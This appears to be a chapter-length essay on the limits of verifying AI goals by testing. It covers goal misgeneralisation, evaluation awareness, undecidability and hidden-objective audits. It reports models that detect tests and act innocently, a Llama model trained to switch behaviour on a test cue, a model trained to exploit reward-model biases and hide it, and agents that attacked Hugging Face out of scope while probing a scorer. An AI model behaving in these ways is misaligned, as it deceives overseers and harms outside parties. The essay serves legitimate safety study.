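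When the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the end play every level the same way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then put the coin in random places the agents could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles and got to the end, but they generally ignored the coin. They kept their skills on the new levels without pursuing the intended goal, which the researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.

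### How often an agent gets the coin by accident

An agent running to the right will pick up some coins because they are in its way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and compared the trained agent with a crude one that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels and the crude one in 55.50 percent. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay behind it.

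The same team then tried to correct the agent's goal without giving it any rewards in the new levels. Their method compared 50 levels in which the coin had moved with the situations that had earned a reward in training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. They trained one agent to maximise the average of the two. For another agent, a person looked at two images and picked the one that showed success.

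| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

Armstrong's company owns the method, so the results are hard for outsiders to check, and even the best agent missed more than a quarter of the coins. Still, a single answer is enough to choose between the two goals once someone has named them and found a situation where they differ, although thinking of the right alternatives is harder.

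Developers can also prevent the problem during training. Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin's position in just 2 percent of the training levels made agents much more likely to learn to pursue it, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

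A few varied examples may not always be enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

In a different maze, the agent had learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem. Its training didn't determine whether the reward was for yellow things or for lines. As with the worn adding machine, we can therefore call this a mistake only if we know which the designers meant.

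### To the right, or to the wall

Even with the coin ruled out, the agent might have been seeking the end of the level, heading for the wall that stood there in training, or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with levels whose end wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going.

The researchers also looked inside the network, which has two parts. The *actor* chooses the moves. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and the training algorithm uses these estimates to calculate whether a move turned out better or worse than expected. The critic seems an obvious checkpoint for the agent's values because it assigns a number to every situation.

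On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin made no noticeable difference. This matches the agent's behaviour. But in levels with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall and fell once the agent had passed it. An examiner who relied on the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall or come back to it.

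This probably happened because the actor doesn't use the critic's output when it chooses a move. The critic helped train the actor, but the two learned different things from the same levels. So an examiner who finds a state that seems to measure value still has to check, for example by changing it, that the agent's choices depend on it.

### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

Suppose an agent has a single choice, left or right, and always goes right. Each of these reward functions would make that a best choice:

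| Reward function | Left | Right | Best choice | Best choice if going right costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | right | right |
| B | 0 | 1 | right | left |
| C | −6 | −5 | right | left |
| D | 0 | 0 | either | left |

Any reward function fits the behaviour if it scores right at least as highly as left. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward function from an agent's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, is optimal. The set is large, and it always includes the function that gives zero to everything, because every policy then earns the same reward.

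Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats other policies by as much as possible. Of the four reward functions in the table, this rule would select A, but the agent's behaviour is just as consistent with B.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. B and C differ only by a constant, so they lead to the same choice in every case of this kind. New situations can remove some of the remaining ambiguity. For example, a penalty of 2 for going right separates A from B. Moving the coin in CoinRun similarly separated the two goals by creating levels in which they led to different actions.

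### A goal or its opposite

These inferences all assume that the agent chooses what is best by its own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe an agent with a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into a policy:

p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the policy π. An agent that always goes right may like going right and choose the action with the highest score. It may also dislike going right and choose the action with the lowest score, or it may be indifferent and go right out of fixed habit.

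Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. More observation can't identify the reward function, since they already assume that the observer knows the whole policy.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help identify a person's aims either. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that gives the explanation. Any pair of planner and reward function determines the policy, so a description of the pair can't be much shorter than a description of the policy. The explanation that treats behavior as habit is nearly that short, because it consists of the policy and a reward of zero. A realistic account of a person's aims and biases would be longer. Even given such an account, we can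 reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner seek the lowest score instead of the highest, which produces the same behavior with an only slightly longer program. The argument is partly informal because program length depends on the programming language, but it would be surprising if a natural choice of language reversed the result.

They conclude that the observer must make assumptions about how reward and behaviour are related, for example that people usually get what they want when the choice is easy. They call such assumptions *normative* because observation alone can't supply them.

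Armstrong and Mindermann are mainly concerned with machines that infer what people want and then try to provide it, where getting the sign wrong would be disastrous. But when predicting what a network will do, the sign is often just a matter of notation. Suppose a network computes a number for each action and takes the action with the highest number. We can say that it maximises benefit, with higher numbers meaning more benefit, or that it minimises harm, with higher numbers meaning less harm. We have the same freedom in describing the logic gate as computing AND or OR. Both descriptions of the network predict the same actions, and no checkpoint can distinguish them. They lead to different predictions only when someone gives the inferred reward function to a different planner.

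### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for whether an ambiguity is harmful. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, such as demonstrations by an expert, and let g(R) be what we want to compute from R, such as the best policy. The ambiguity in the data is harmless if

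f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In other words, whenever the data can't separate two reward functions, choosing the wrong one must make no difference to the result.

One harmless change is *potential shaping*. Suppose we give every position s in a game a number Φ(s), and for each move from s to s′ we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The factor γ, just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. When we add up a whole sequence of moves, each position's bonus on arrival cancels its charge on departure:

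(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

The total depends only on where the agent started, so it gives no sequence of moves an advantage over another. The altered reward function therefore has the same best policies as the original in every environment, even though the two may look quite different.

A second change is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose one door leads to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, and a second door gives a certain reward of 6. An agent that always takes the second door might have rewards of 10 and 0 for the two rooms, or 0 and 10, because the average is 5 either way, which is less than 6. If the first door starts leading to room 1 nine times out of ten, the average becomes 9 under the first pair of rewards and 1 under the second, so the agent should switch doors only if it has the first pair.

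Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the likely results of an action change, a reward function that fitted the original data perfectly may give that action any average reward. The theorem covers many kinds of data, including demonstrations by an optimal agent, and holds even with unlimited data. It requires that rewards can depend on where an action leads, as they do with the rooms.

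The data also provide no information about the reward in situations that an agent could never reach in training, so the learned reward function there depends mostly on the tendencies of the learning algorithm. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle is such a situation, although the problem isn't quite the same because CoinRun's developers knew the reward function and the agent had to learn the behaviour. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments, and the 2 percent of varied levels in effect provided such data.

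### A short test of values

An examiner who only wants to know whether an agent's values are acceptable doesn't need to identify its reward function. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) calls a robot aligned with a person in a given environment if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function. The robot's own reward function may have quite different numbers. Under certain assumptions, a few questions can establish that the robot is aligned.

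The paper illustrates this with a grid in which a robot must reach a green cell, preferably without entering the water. The person's reward function gives 50 for green, −1 for each white cell of dry land and −50 for each blue cell of water. Two questions are enough to check any robot in this grid.

A simplified version with three possible routes shows how the questions work:

| Route | Green cells | White cells | Blue cells | Person's score |
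|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1 | 6 | 0 | 44 |
| Through the water | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Wandering until time runs out | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Suppose the robot's reward function is also a weighted sum of the three colours, with unknown weights g, w and b. The examiner asks whether the robot prefers the dry route to wandering. If it does, then g + 6w > 10w, so g > 4w. The examiner then asks whether it prefers the dry route to the one through the water. If it does, then g + 6w > g + 2w + b, so 4w > b. A robot that answers yes to both and acts on its preferences will take the dry route, as the person would want.

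A robot with weights of 5, −1 and −5 passes, because 5 is more than −4 and −4 is more than −5. Its weights aren't proportional to the person's, but this makes no difference until the dry route gets longer. If the dry route crosses ten white cells instead of six, the robot scores it at −5 and the water route at −2, so the robot takes the water route. The person still prefers the dry route, by 40 to −2. Passing the two questions therefore verifies the robot only for the first grid.

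For the certificate to hold, the examiner must know or assume all of the following:

- the person's own reward function
- the features that matter (colours, in the example), and that the robot's reward function is a weighted sum of the same features
- what each available action leads to
- that the robot always takes an action that is best by its own reward function
- that its answers come from the reward function that guides its actions.

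As with the finite tests for sealed machines, the guarantee is possible because these assumptions exclude most rivals in advance. The fourth and fifth assumptions would fail for the CoinRun agent if the examiner questioned its critic. The critic would rank being at the wall above being past it, but the actor would go past it anyway. A model with a hidden objective could also give answers that don't match its actions.

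The requirement of a weighted sum still allows complicated reward functions, because a feature can be any quantity that a neural network has learned to compute. But the person and the robot must share those features. Brown and colleagues also tried to relax the requirement that the person can write down a reward function. In a driving simulation, they estimated the reward function from 100 choices that a simulated person made between pairs of routes. One of the resulting tests classified every robot correctly with six questions. In a small pilot with real people's choices, the test was right 72 percent of the time.

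Watching a robot's actions gives weaker evidence than learning its preferences. If the examiner can ask only which action the robot would take in a given situation, no test can establish exact alignment, because a robot that sometimes acts at random might choose differently next time.

Brown and colleagues prove that two tests can establish that a robot is approximately aligned across infinitely many environments with the same possible situations and the same reward function. But the robot must be perfectly rational, and each test must take place in an environment built for the purpose and reveal the robot's entire policy there. Verifying values is therefore possible in principle, though nobody could meet these conditions for a large language model.

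### How training chooses between equally good solutions

The CoinRun agent's training rewarded both goals equally, but the agent consistently learned to go right rather than to the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that going right was easier to learn. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) discusses a mathematical theory that describes this kind of preference more precisely.

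The theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, compares two solutions to the same learning problem, one simple and one complex. It assumes an ideal learner that weighs up all possible settings of a network's weights by the rules of probability. After n training examples, the balance between the solutions is roughly

log(odds in favour of the simple solution) = C × log n − L × n.

C is the difference in complexity between the two solutions, and L is how much lower the complex solution's average error is on the data. If C is 10 and L is 0.01, the learner favours the simple solution until it has seen about 9,100 examples, and the complex one after that. If the two solutions fit equally well, L is 0, and more examples of the same kind only strengthen the learner's preference for the simple one.

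This may explain CoinRun. When the coin is always at the end, L is 0 and the simpler goal wins. Moving the coin in 2 percent of levels makes L slightly greater than 0. With enough training, even a small L is decisive, because n grows much faster than log n.

This is only a suggestion, because nobody has measured the complexity of the two goals. Ordinary training also adjusts one set of weights step by step, without comparing all possible sets. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to experiments in which small transformers nevertheless behaved much as the theory predicts, moving first towards a simpler solution and later to a more complex one. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning adds a complication, because the agent's actions determine what data it sees. For example, an agent that never turns back will rarely learn what it could have found behind it.

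Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that developers can't be confident about a model's behaviour in new settings until they understand how training data shapes its internal structure. They consider the objection that trial and error might be enough, and reply that engineers needed a theory of heat once they ran steam engines at extreme pressures. CoinRun partly supports both views. The agent's success on ordinary levels was no evidence about which goal it had, but the remedy took little effort and no theory once someone thought of moving the coin.

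### From a known computation to a known goal

An examiner who worked out every step of the actor's computation might find one step that scores the places each move would lead to and a later step that picks the move with the highest score. It would then be natural to call the scoring rule the agent's goal. But the actor may have no scoring step. It may have learned to press "right" and to jump when something is in the way, in which case "it wants to reach the end" only summarizes what the agent usually does.

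The difference would show in a level where the only path to the end first goes left. An agent that plans its way to the end should turn left, whereas one with a habit of moving right would get stuck. Both would go through the wall, so that doesn't separate them.

Langosco and colleagues propose measuring the difference from behaviour. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals, with how probable the path would be if the agent were a simple device that reacts only to the square in front of it. They tested this on grid paths generated by rules they had written. In one test, the goal moved but the path still led efficiently to its old position, which is competent pursuit of the wrong goal. They calculated a probability above 99.9 percent that this path came from a goal-seeker. The probability was about 7 percent for a path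 that showed a lack of skill, beginning in an unfamiliar place and wandering at random unless it met a memorised route. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it is hard to decide which goals to include and how likely each is beforehand.

If an examiner established that the CoinRun agent plans its way as far right as possible, they could predict much of what it would do in levels nobody has built. It would leave a coin behind if fetching it meant turning back, and it would take a detour to the left if that were the only way forward. To predict whether it would survive the detour, they would also need to know how well it jumps. They could also predict that more training on levels with the coin at the end would make the agent better at getting past monsters but would not teach it to go back for a coin.

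## A language model that can tell when it is being tested

The CoinRun agent's two possible goals led to different actions only once researchers moved the coin. With a language model, the difference between familiar and unfamiliar situations may be whether it is being tested. Examiners often write artificial scenarios, and if these look different from ordinary requests, a model can respond differently to them than to real users. *Evaluation awareness* means that a system's behaviour depends on signs of a test. The model only has to respond to some feature of the input that tends to accompany testing. It doesn't have to think "this is a test", although the term suggests that it does.

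In *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) works out what an examiner can learn about such a model from its behaviour, and asks when tests can establish that the model is *aligned*, meaning that it acts on the aims people intended it to have.

### Hypotheses that pass the same tests

An *evaluation regime*, E, is a finite testing procedure, such as a benchmark or a set of staged conversations. It determines which exchanges between examiner and model can occur during testing. The *signal*, Z, is anything the model can observe that is correlated with the regime, such as a standard opening message or the format of a question. It doesn't have to identify the regime reliably.

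A hypothesis, θ, is an account of what the model would do in any exchange. It might take the form of a reward function or a list of rules, as long as it implies a policy

π_θ(a | h, z),

which gives the probability of reply a after conversation h, when the signal is z.

Two hypotheses are *normatively indistinguishable* under E if they give the same probability to every record that E could produce. All hypotheses that match in this way form an *indistinguishability class*. Passing a test shows at most that the true hypothesis about the model is in the same class as some aligned hypothesis.

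Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts. In *deployment*, the ordinary use that follows testing, the guardrails are present only half the time. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. Another follows the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Each agent made 100,000 attempts in testing and 100,000 in deployment.

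| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut when guardrails are missing | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The agents failed nine and eight times in the tests, so nobody could have told them apart from those results.

Santos-Grueiro also describes an agent that doesn't seek shortcuts but fails without the guardrails because it needs them to find its way. Bad behaviour after a cue disappears therefore doesn't show that an agent was exploiting the test, since the agent may only have learned to rely on the cue because it was always there.

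The general theorem makes three assumptions:

- The examiner observes behaviour in only a finite set of exchanges.
- The possible hypotheses include some whose policies depend on the signal.
- Two of the hypotheses agree on every exchange that can occur in testing, for every value the signal can take there, but differ on other exchanges.

Under these assumptions, no test within E can tell those two hypotheses apart. In the proof, the probability of a record is a product with one factor for each examiner message and one for each model reply, averaged over the values of the signal. The examiner's factors don't depend on the hypothesis, and the model's factors are equal by assumption, so the products are equal too.

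### What the theorem leaves open

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that two such hypotheses exist. The proof would also work for a model that couldn't recognise tests, and the machines in Moore's theorem couldn't. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) similarly proves that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all but is catastrophically unsafe on an input outside the set. As with Moore's rival machines, the policy depends on which tests are chosen, and one more test would expose it.

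Evaluation awareness undermines random sampling. Random tests of a sealed machine supported an estimate of how often it fails. For a language model, such an estimate assumes that the model responds to a request the same way in a test as in use. If some cue gives the test away, the model may behave differently even when the requests are identical, and sampling more requests doesn't correct the estimate.

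The theorem also doesn't show how likely the troublesome hypothesis is. Suppose an examiner thinks a model has a 90 percent chance of being aligned, a 9 percent chance of misbehaving openly, and a 1 percent chance of misbehaving only outside tests. If the model passes a test that an openly misbehaving model would certainly fail, the probability that it is aligned rises to 90/91, or about 98.9 percent. The test rules out open misbehavior, but the odds between the aligned model and the one that switches are still 90 to 1. Those odds have to come from something other than the test, such as knowledge of how developers trained the model.

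Santos-Grueiro accepts most of these limits. He calls the theorem a conditional limitation, not a universal impossibility result, and denies that it makes testing useless or that good behaviour implies deception. He also accepts that an examiner could in principle identify the right hypothesis if the possible policies were simple enough, for example if they could not represent context. The limit on the number of states served the same purpose for sealed machines.

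### A small model trained to switch

Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to show that a language model can contain such a policy. The model was trained to output the label REFUSE if an opening message announced an evaluation, and COMPLY if it announced deployment. The labels stood in for two kinds of conduct, so the experiment involved no harmful text. The model chose the right label every time on requests that had not appeared in training.

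This result depended on the exact wording of the messages. Santos-Grueiro then used reworded messages with the same meanings in 2,880 trials.

| Meaning of the reworded message | REFUSE | COMPLY | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The model gave the right label in 15.9 percent of all trials. Among the 960 trials with a valid label, it was right in 47.8 percent, which Santos-Grueiro describes as residual ambiguity about which policy to select. But 959 of the 960 labels were REFUSE, so the 47.8 percent mainly reflects how many of the valid labels happened to follow an evaluation message. The model showed no sign of distinguishing the two meanings, and had learned to respond to particular phrases rather than to evaluations in general.

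Santos-Grueiro also subtracts the 15.9 percent from the near-perfect score with the original wording and gets a "policy risk gap" of about 84 percentage points. He interprets this as the share of cases in which the model selects a different policy once the evaluation is less explicit. The counts don't support that interpretation, because half of the reworded trials were meant to signal deployment, and in the other half the model never switched to COMPLY. It gave either the evaluation label or no label.

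The experiment shows that an ordinary language model can store two policies and choose between them using a cue. Santos-Grueiro takes it as an answer to people who expect training to favour simple policies without hidden conditions, because standard training methods and a small dataset were enough to produce the switch. However, he trained the model to switch. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn to do so while its developers were training it for something else, which is the question that matters for deployed systems.

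An examiner could also easily expose the switch without looking inside the model, by running a test with the deployment message. Santos-Grueiro concludes that examiners need access to a model's internal states, because two models can give the same replies while their activations differ. Such access would add evidence, but examiners can also make progress by changing the cues in their tests, provided they can guess which ones matter.

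### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. It can also respond to cues that it doesn't report when asked whether it is being tested. Examiners therefore have to measure recognition and its effect on behaviour separately.

Examiners can test whether a model recognises tests by mixing test scenarios with records of real conversations and asking the model to sort them. They can also count how often its written reasoning mentions a test, although a model that writes little reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra often does, may recognise tests without mentioning them. To measure how recognition affects behaviour, examiners need to keep the request the same and change only the cue that suggests a test.

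Santos-Grueiro derives a mathematical connection between the two measurements. Let R be the regime, either testing or deployment with equal probability, and let I(Z; R) be the amount of information that the model's observations carry about it. Let V be the largest difference, between the two regimes, in the probability of any kind of response. Then

V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R)),

with information measured in natural units. If the observations carry no information about the regime, V must be zero.

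Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 95 percent of the time in tests and 75 percent of the time in deployment. Someone who saw only its responses could guess "test" after each refusal and "deployment" otherwise, and would be right 60 percent of the time. The model's responses can't contain more information about whether it is being tested than its observations do, so an ideal guesser who saw those observations would be right at least as often. More generally, a difference of V requires observations that allow an accuracy of at least (1 + V)/2.

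Making tests more realistic therefore limits how much a model's behaviour can change overall, but it gives much less protection against rare disasters. A model that does something catastrophic in one deployment out of 10,000 and never in a test needs only 50.005 percent accuracy in telling tests from deployment. No practical measurement could show that the two are that hard to tell apart.

Several findings suggest that real models recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants AI development to stop until researchers have solved alignment, summarises some of the evidence in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. According to this summary, Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that AI models can detect when someone is testing them and act innocently to pass tests they would otherwise fail.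 The effect on test results is the important part for Santos-Grueiro's problem.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reports an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues further trained models on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that evaluation awareness can inflate safety scores. But the training might instead have made the models more cautious in general. To separate the two explanations, an examiner could put the same requests in a form that looks like ordinary use. If refusals increased just as much there, general caution would explain the result.

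Großmann also cites work by Kale and colleagues (2026), who found that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know that someone is observing them.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, later reported that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. As Großmann recounts, agents noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued anyway, and one justified this by saying that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same. Their interest in the scorer suggests that they were responding to being tested, but this led them to do something worse than the task required.

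The evidence supports Santos-Grueiro's assumption that models' policies can depend on signs of testing. It doesn't show that any particular model is aligned in tests and misaligned elsewhere, and a change in how often a model refuses is much smaller than a complete switch of goals.

### Truthful, or truthful until later

The philosopher Marcus Arvan claims something much stronger, that no research can ever show a language model to be aligned. Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, summarises his argument, which he had published in a journal. It goes roughly as follows:

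1. People can put a language model in an endless variety of situations, and researchers can observe only a tiny part of them.
2. For any set of observations, a good rule and a bad rule fit equally well. Arvan's examples are "tell humans the truth" and a rule of telling the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and lying after that.
3. Evidence from inside the model has the same limitation, because researchers collect it in the same small set of situations.
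4. Giving the model better goals doesn't help, since it may have learned a bad interpretation of them that also fits everything seen so far.
5. Researchers therefore can't know that a model is aligned until it misbehaves, when it may be too late.

The date in the example has passed, but anyone can substitute a later one, just as Moore's rival machine could always invert its outputs one symbol later.

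Up to the final step, this is a version of an old problem about learning from experience. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Likewise, every safe crossing of a bridge so far fits both "this bridge holds cars" and "this bridge holds cars until next Tuesday". If we couldn't reasonably believe either of two rules that fit the evidence equally well, we would have no reason to trust bridges, medicines or other people.

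This is a particular problem for Arvan's own proposal. He suggests that we can make AI systems behave adequately only by the means we use with people, which are police, military and social practices that encourage good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But all our evidence about deterrence also fits the rule "punishment deters only until next Tuesday". If past evidence can still support confidence in the police, it can in principle support confidence in a test too.

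Arvan could correctly reply that we are much more familiar with people and bridges than with language models. We trust a bridge partly because we understand steel, and nothing about steel would make it respond to the day of the week. We trust most people partly because we have long experience of how people behave when their circumstances change. But this reply replaces the logical argument with a practical one that depends on how much we know about the causes of a model's behaviour, so more research could change the answer.

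The practical worry is also more serious for a model than for a bridge, because a model with bad goals and enough understanding of its situation could choose to fail at a moment that testers had missed. The absence of failures would then be much weaker evidence of safety than it is for a bridge. Arvan argues that a misaligned model's best strategy is to hide, so we would probably discover the misalignment only after the model had caused harm. This argument depends on the model having such goals and being able to carry out the strategy, and the underdetermination of rules by evidence establishes neither.

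The fact that infinitely many bad rules fit the evidence doesn't show that misalignment is likely, because counting rules doesn't give their probabilities. We could list "truthful until Monday", "truthful until Tuesday" and so on without end, or group them all as "truthful until some later date" and count just two possibilities, that one and "always truthful". The evidence also fits infinitely many rules on which a model that is truthful now will lie on only one Monday, or become more helpful on some future date. To say which rules are probable, we have to know something about how training produces them.

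A model also needs some way to follow the later part of a rule. If it will start lying when it gains power, something in its computation must respond to having power. Arvan's third step omits this requirement. An examiner can look for this mechanism inside the network, as they could look for the extra check that a quus machine needs. But language models already represent dates, tests and people in authority for ordinary reasons, so finding such a representation wouldn't show that it makes the model change its behavior.

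Arvan is right that safety tests have an important practical limit. No test has given a language model real power over humanity. Examiners can only simulate that power, and a model might respond to signs of the simulation.

### Can one program check every AI system?

Other writers use the theory of computation to try to prove that verification is impossible. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't.

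Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply this to AI. They assume that people have already managed to write a *judge*, a program that looks at an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. Their informal version of the proof has these steps:

1. Call a model aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input.
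2. Suppose a verifier could read the code of any model and always report correctly whether the model is aligned.
3. Build a model that contains the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. (Programs can be written so that they have access to their own code.)
4. If the verifier reports "aligned", the model gives an output that the judge rejects. If it reports "misaligned", the model gives only outputs that the judge accepts.
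5. The verifier is wrong about this model in either case, so no verifier can be right about every model.

A less circular example is a chatbot that reads a number and insults the user only when the number is even, greater than 2 and not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and mathematicians have neither proved it nor found a counterexample. The chatbot is aligned if and only if the conjecture is true, so a verifier that worked for every program would have to settle it.

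The proof is correct, but it rules out only a verifier that returns the right answer for every possible program. A verifier that sometimes returns "don't know" could still approve many aligned models and never approve a misaligned one. A developer who wants to use such a verifier can choose a design it can check.

Melo and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, and argue that developers should build systems from parts and operations already proved safe instead of trying to verify an arbitrary finished model. They also point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always stops. If its inputs have at most L bits, a verifier could in principle try all 2^L of them.

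This would take far too long for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 different prompts of 1,000 tokens. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as the model produces it, and substituting a harmless reply whenever the judge rejects one. The combined system's output then always passes the judge, whatever the network does.

The guarantee is no more reliable than the judge. Großmann doubts that people's values are stable and consistent enough to define one. Even a judge with a narrower target would have to recognise harm that isn't visible in the text of a reply. Melo and colleagues also warn that the guarantee can disappear when the model runs in a loop, as it does in an agent, because the judge examined only single outputs and the loop may never end. They propose limiting the number of steps so that the whole system always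 stops. This makes its properties decidable, though not necessarily in a practical amount of time.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, rejects this way out. His argument divides the possible cases:

1. If a general AI system can receive unlimited inputs, Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides safety for every such system. Gödel's incompleteness theorem adds that any consistent formal theory strong enough to describe them leaves some true statements unprovable, and these may include statements about safety.
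2. If the system is finite, an examiner can check it by exhaustive search, but the work may be impossibly large.
3. A certificate for one finite system doesn't cover the others. A theorem proved by Boris Trakhtenbrot in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide, for every safety property, whether it holds across all possible finite configurations.
4. A system that rewrites itself may turn into a different configuration, so a general guarantee would have to cover them all.

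The concession in the second step is larger than the paper's title suggests. Developers need a certificate only for the system they are about to run, not for every possible finite machine, and whether they can get one depends on how much work it takes to check that system.

Self-modification makes this harder but not impossible. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions on how programs change, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next version will keep a given safety property. He infers that nobody can renew a certificate before the change takes place. But he also assumes that a computable rule produces the new version, so developers could compute that version, leave it switched off and try to verify it. They could refuse any change they were unable to verify, though they would then refuse some safe ones. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such measures, including programs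 that come with proofs of their own safety, and says they sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. That seems fair, but engineers routinely make such sacrifices.

The computation needed to check a fixed system remains a serious obstacle. Großmann surveys results showing that even simple properties of ordinary neural networks can be hard to verify. For networks built from max(0, x) neurons, the problem is *NP-complete*, which means no known method is efficient in every case. He notes that these worst-case results don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to check. He still expects general guarantees to be infeasible for systems that people use in open-ended conditions, and Melo and colleagues' constructions don't show otherwise.

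### Tests that a misaligned model would fail

The arguments leave examiners better able to refute a claim than to establish it, as is common in science. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends *stress tests* that start from the argument for a system's safety, identify a property the argument depends on, and search for situations in which that property fails. A single counterexample shows a weakness in the argument, but if the search finds none, an attack that nobody thought of might still have succeeded.

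For an evaluation-aware model, examiners would try to disprove the claim that it behaves the same way in tests and in use. They could keep the request the same and look for any change in the format, the opening message or the apparent stakes that alters the model's behaviour. One clear case would mean that good test results could not be taken as evidence of good conduct in use, even if the model had passed thousands of ordinary tests.

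*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats every safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests. In the philosophy of science, a test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. A benchmark of 10,000 harmful requests can severely test whether a model refuses such requests in that format, but not whether it would refuse them elsewhere, because a model that refuses only when it detects a test would also pass.

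## A language model with a hidden objective, examined by separate teams

To test an auditing method, researchers need a model whose aims somebody already knows. They can make one by training a model to have a *hidden objective*, a goal that shapes its behaviour but that it does not disclose. They then ask people who don't know the objective to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known exercise of this kind in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

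### Fifty-two invented biases

The objective concerned *reward models*, networks that score a language model's responses during training in place of human judges. Reward models can have biases that people don't share. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, Marks and colleagues invented 52 such biases, including a preference for chocolate in any recipe, and taught a version of Claude about them. The model learned to write what reward models would supposedly score highly, even when users wouldn't want it, and then learned to hide this when questioned.

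Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained the model on synthetic documents describing the biases, then on pairs of responses, favouring the ones that exploited more biases. Finally, they used Claude to write conversations designed to extract a confession, and trained the model not to give one.

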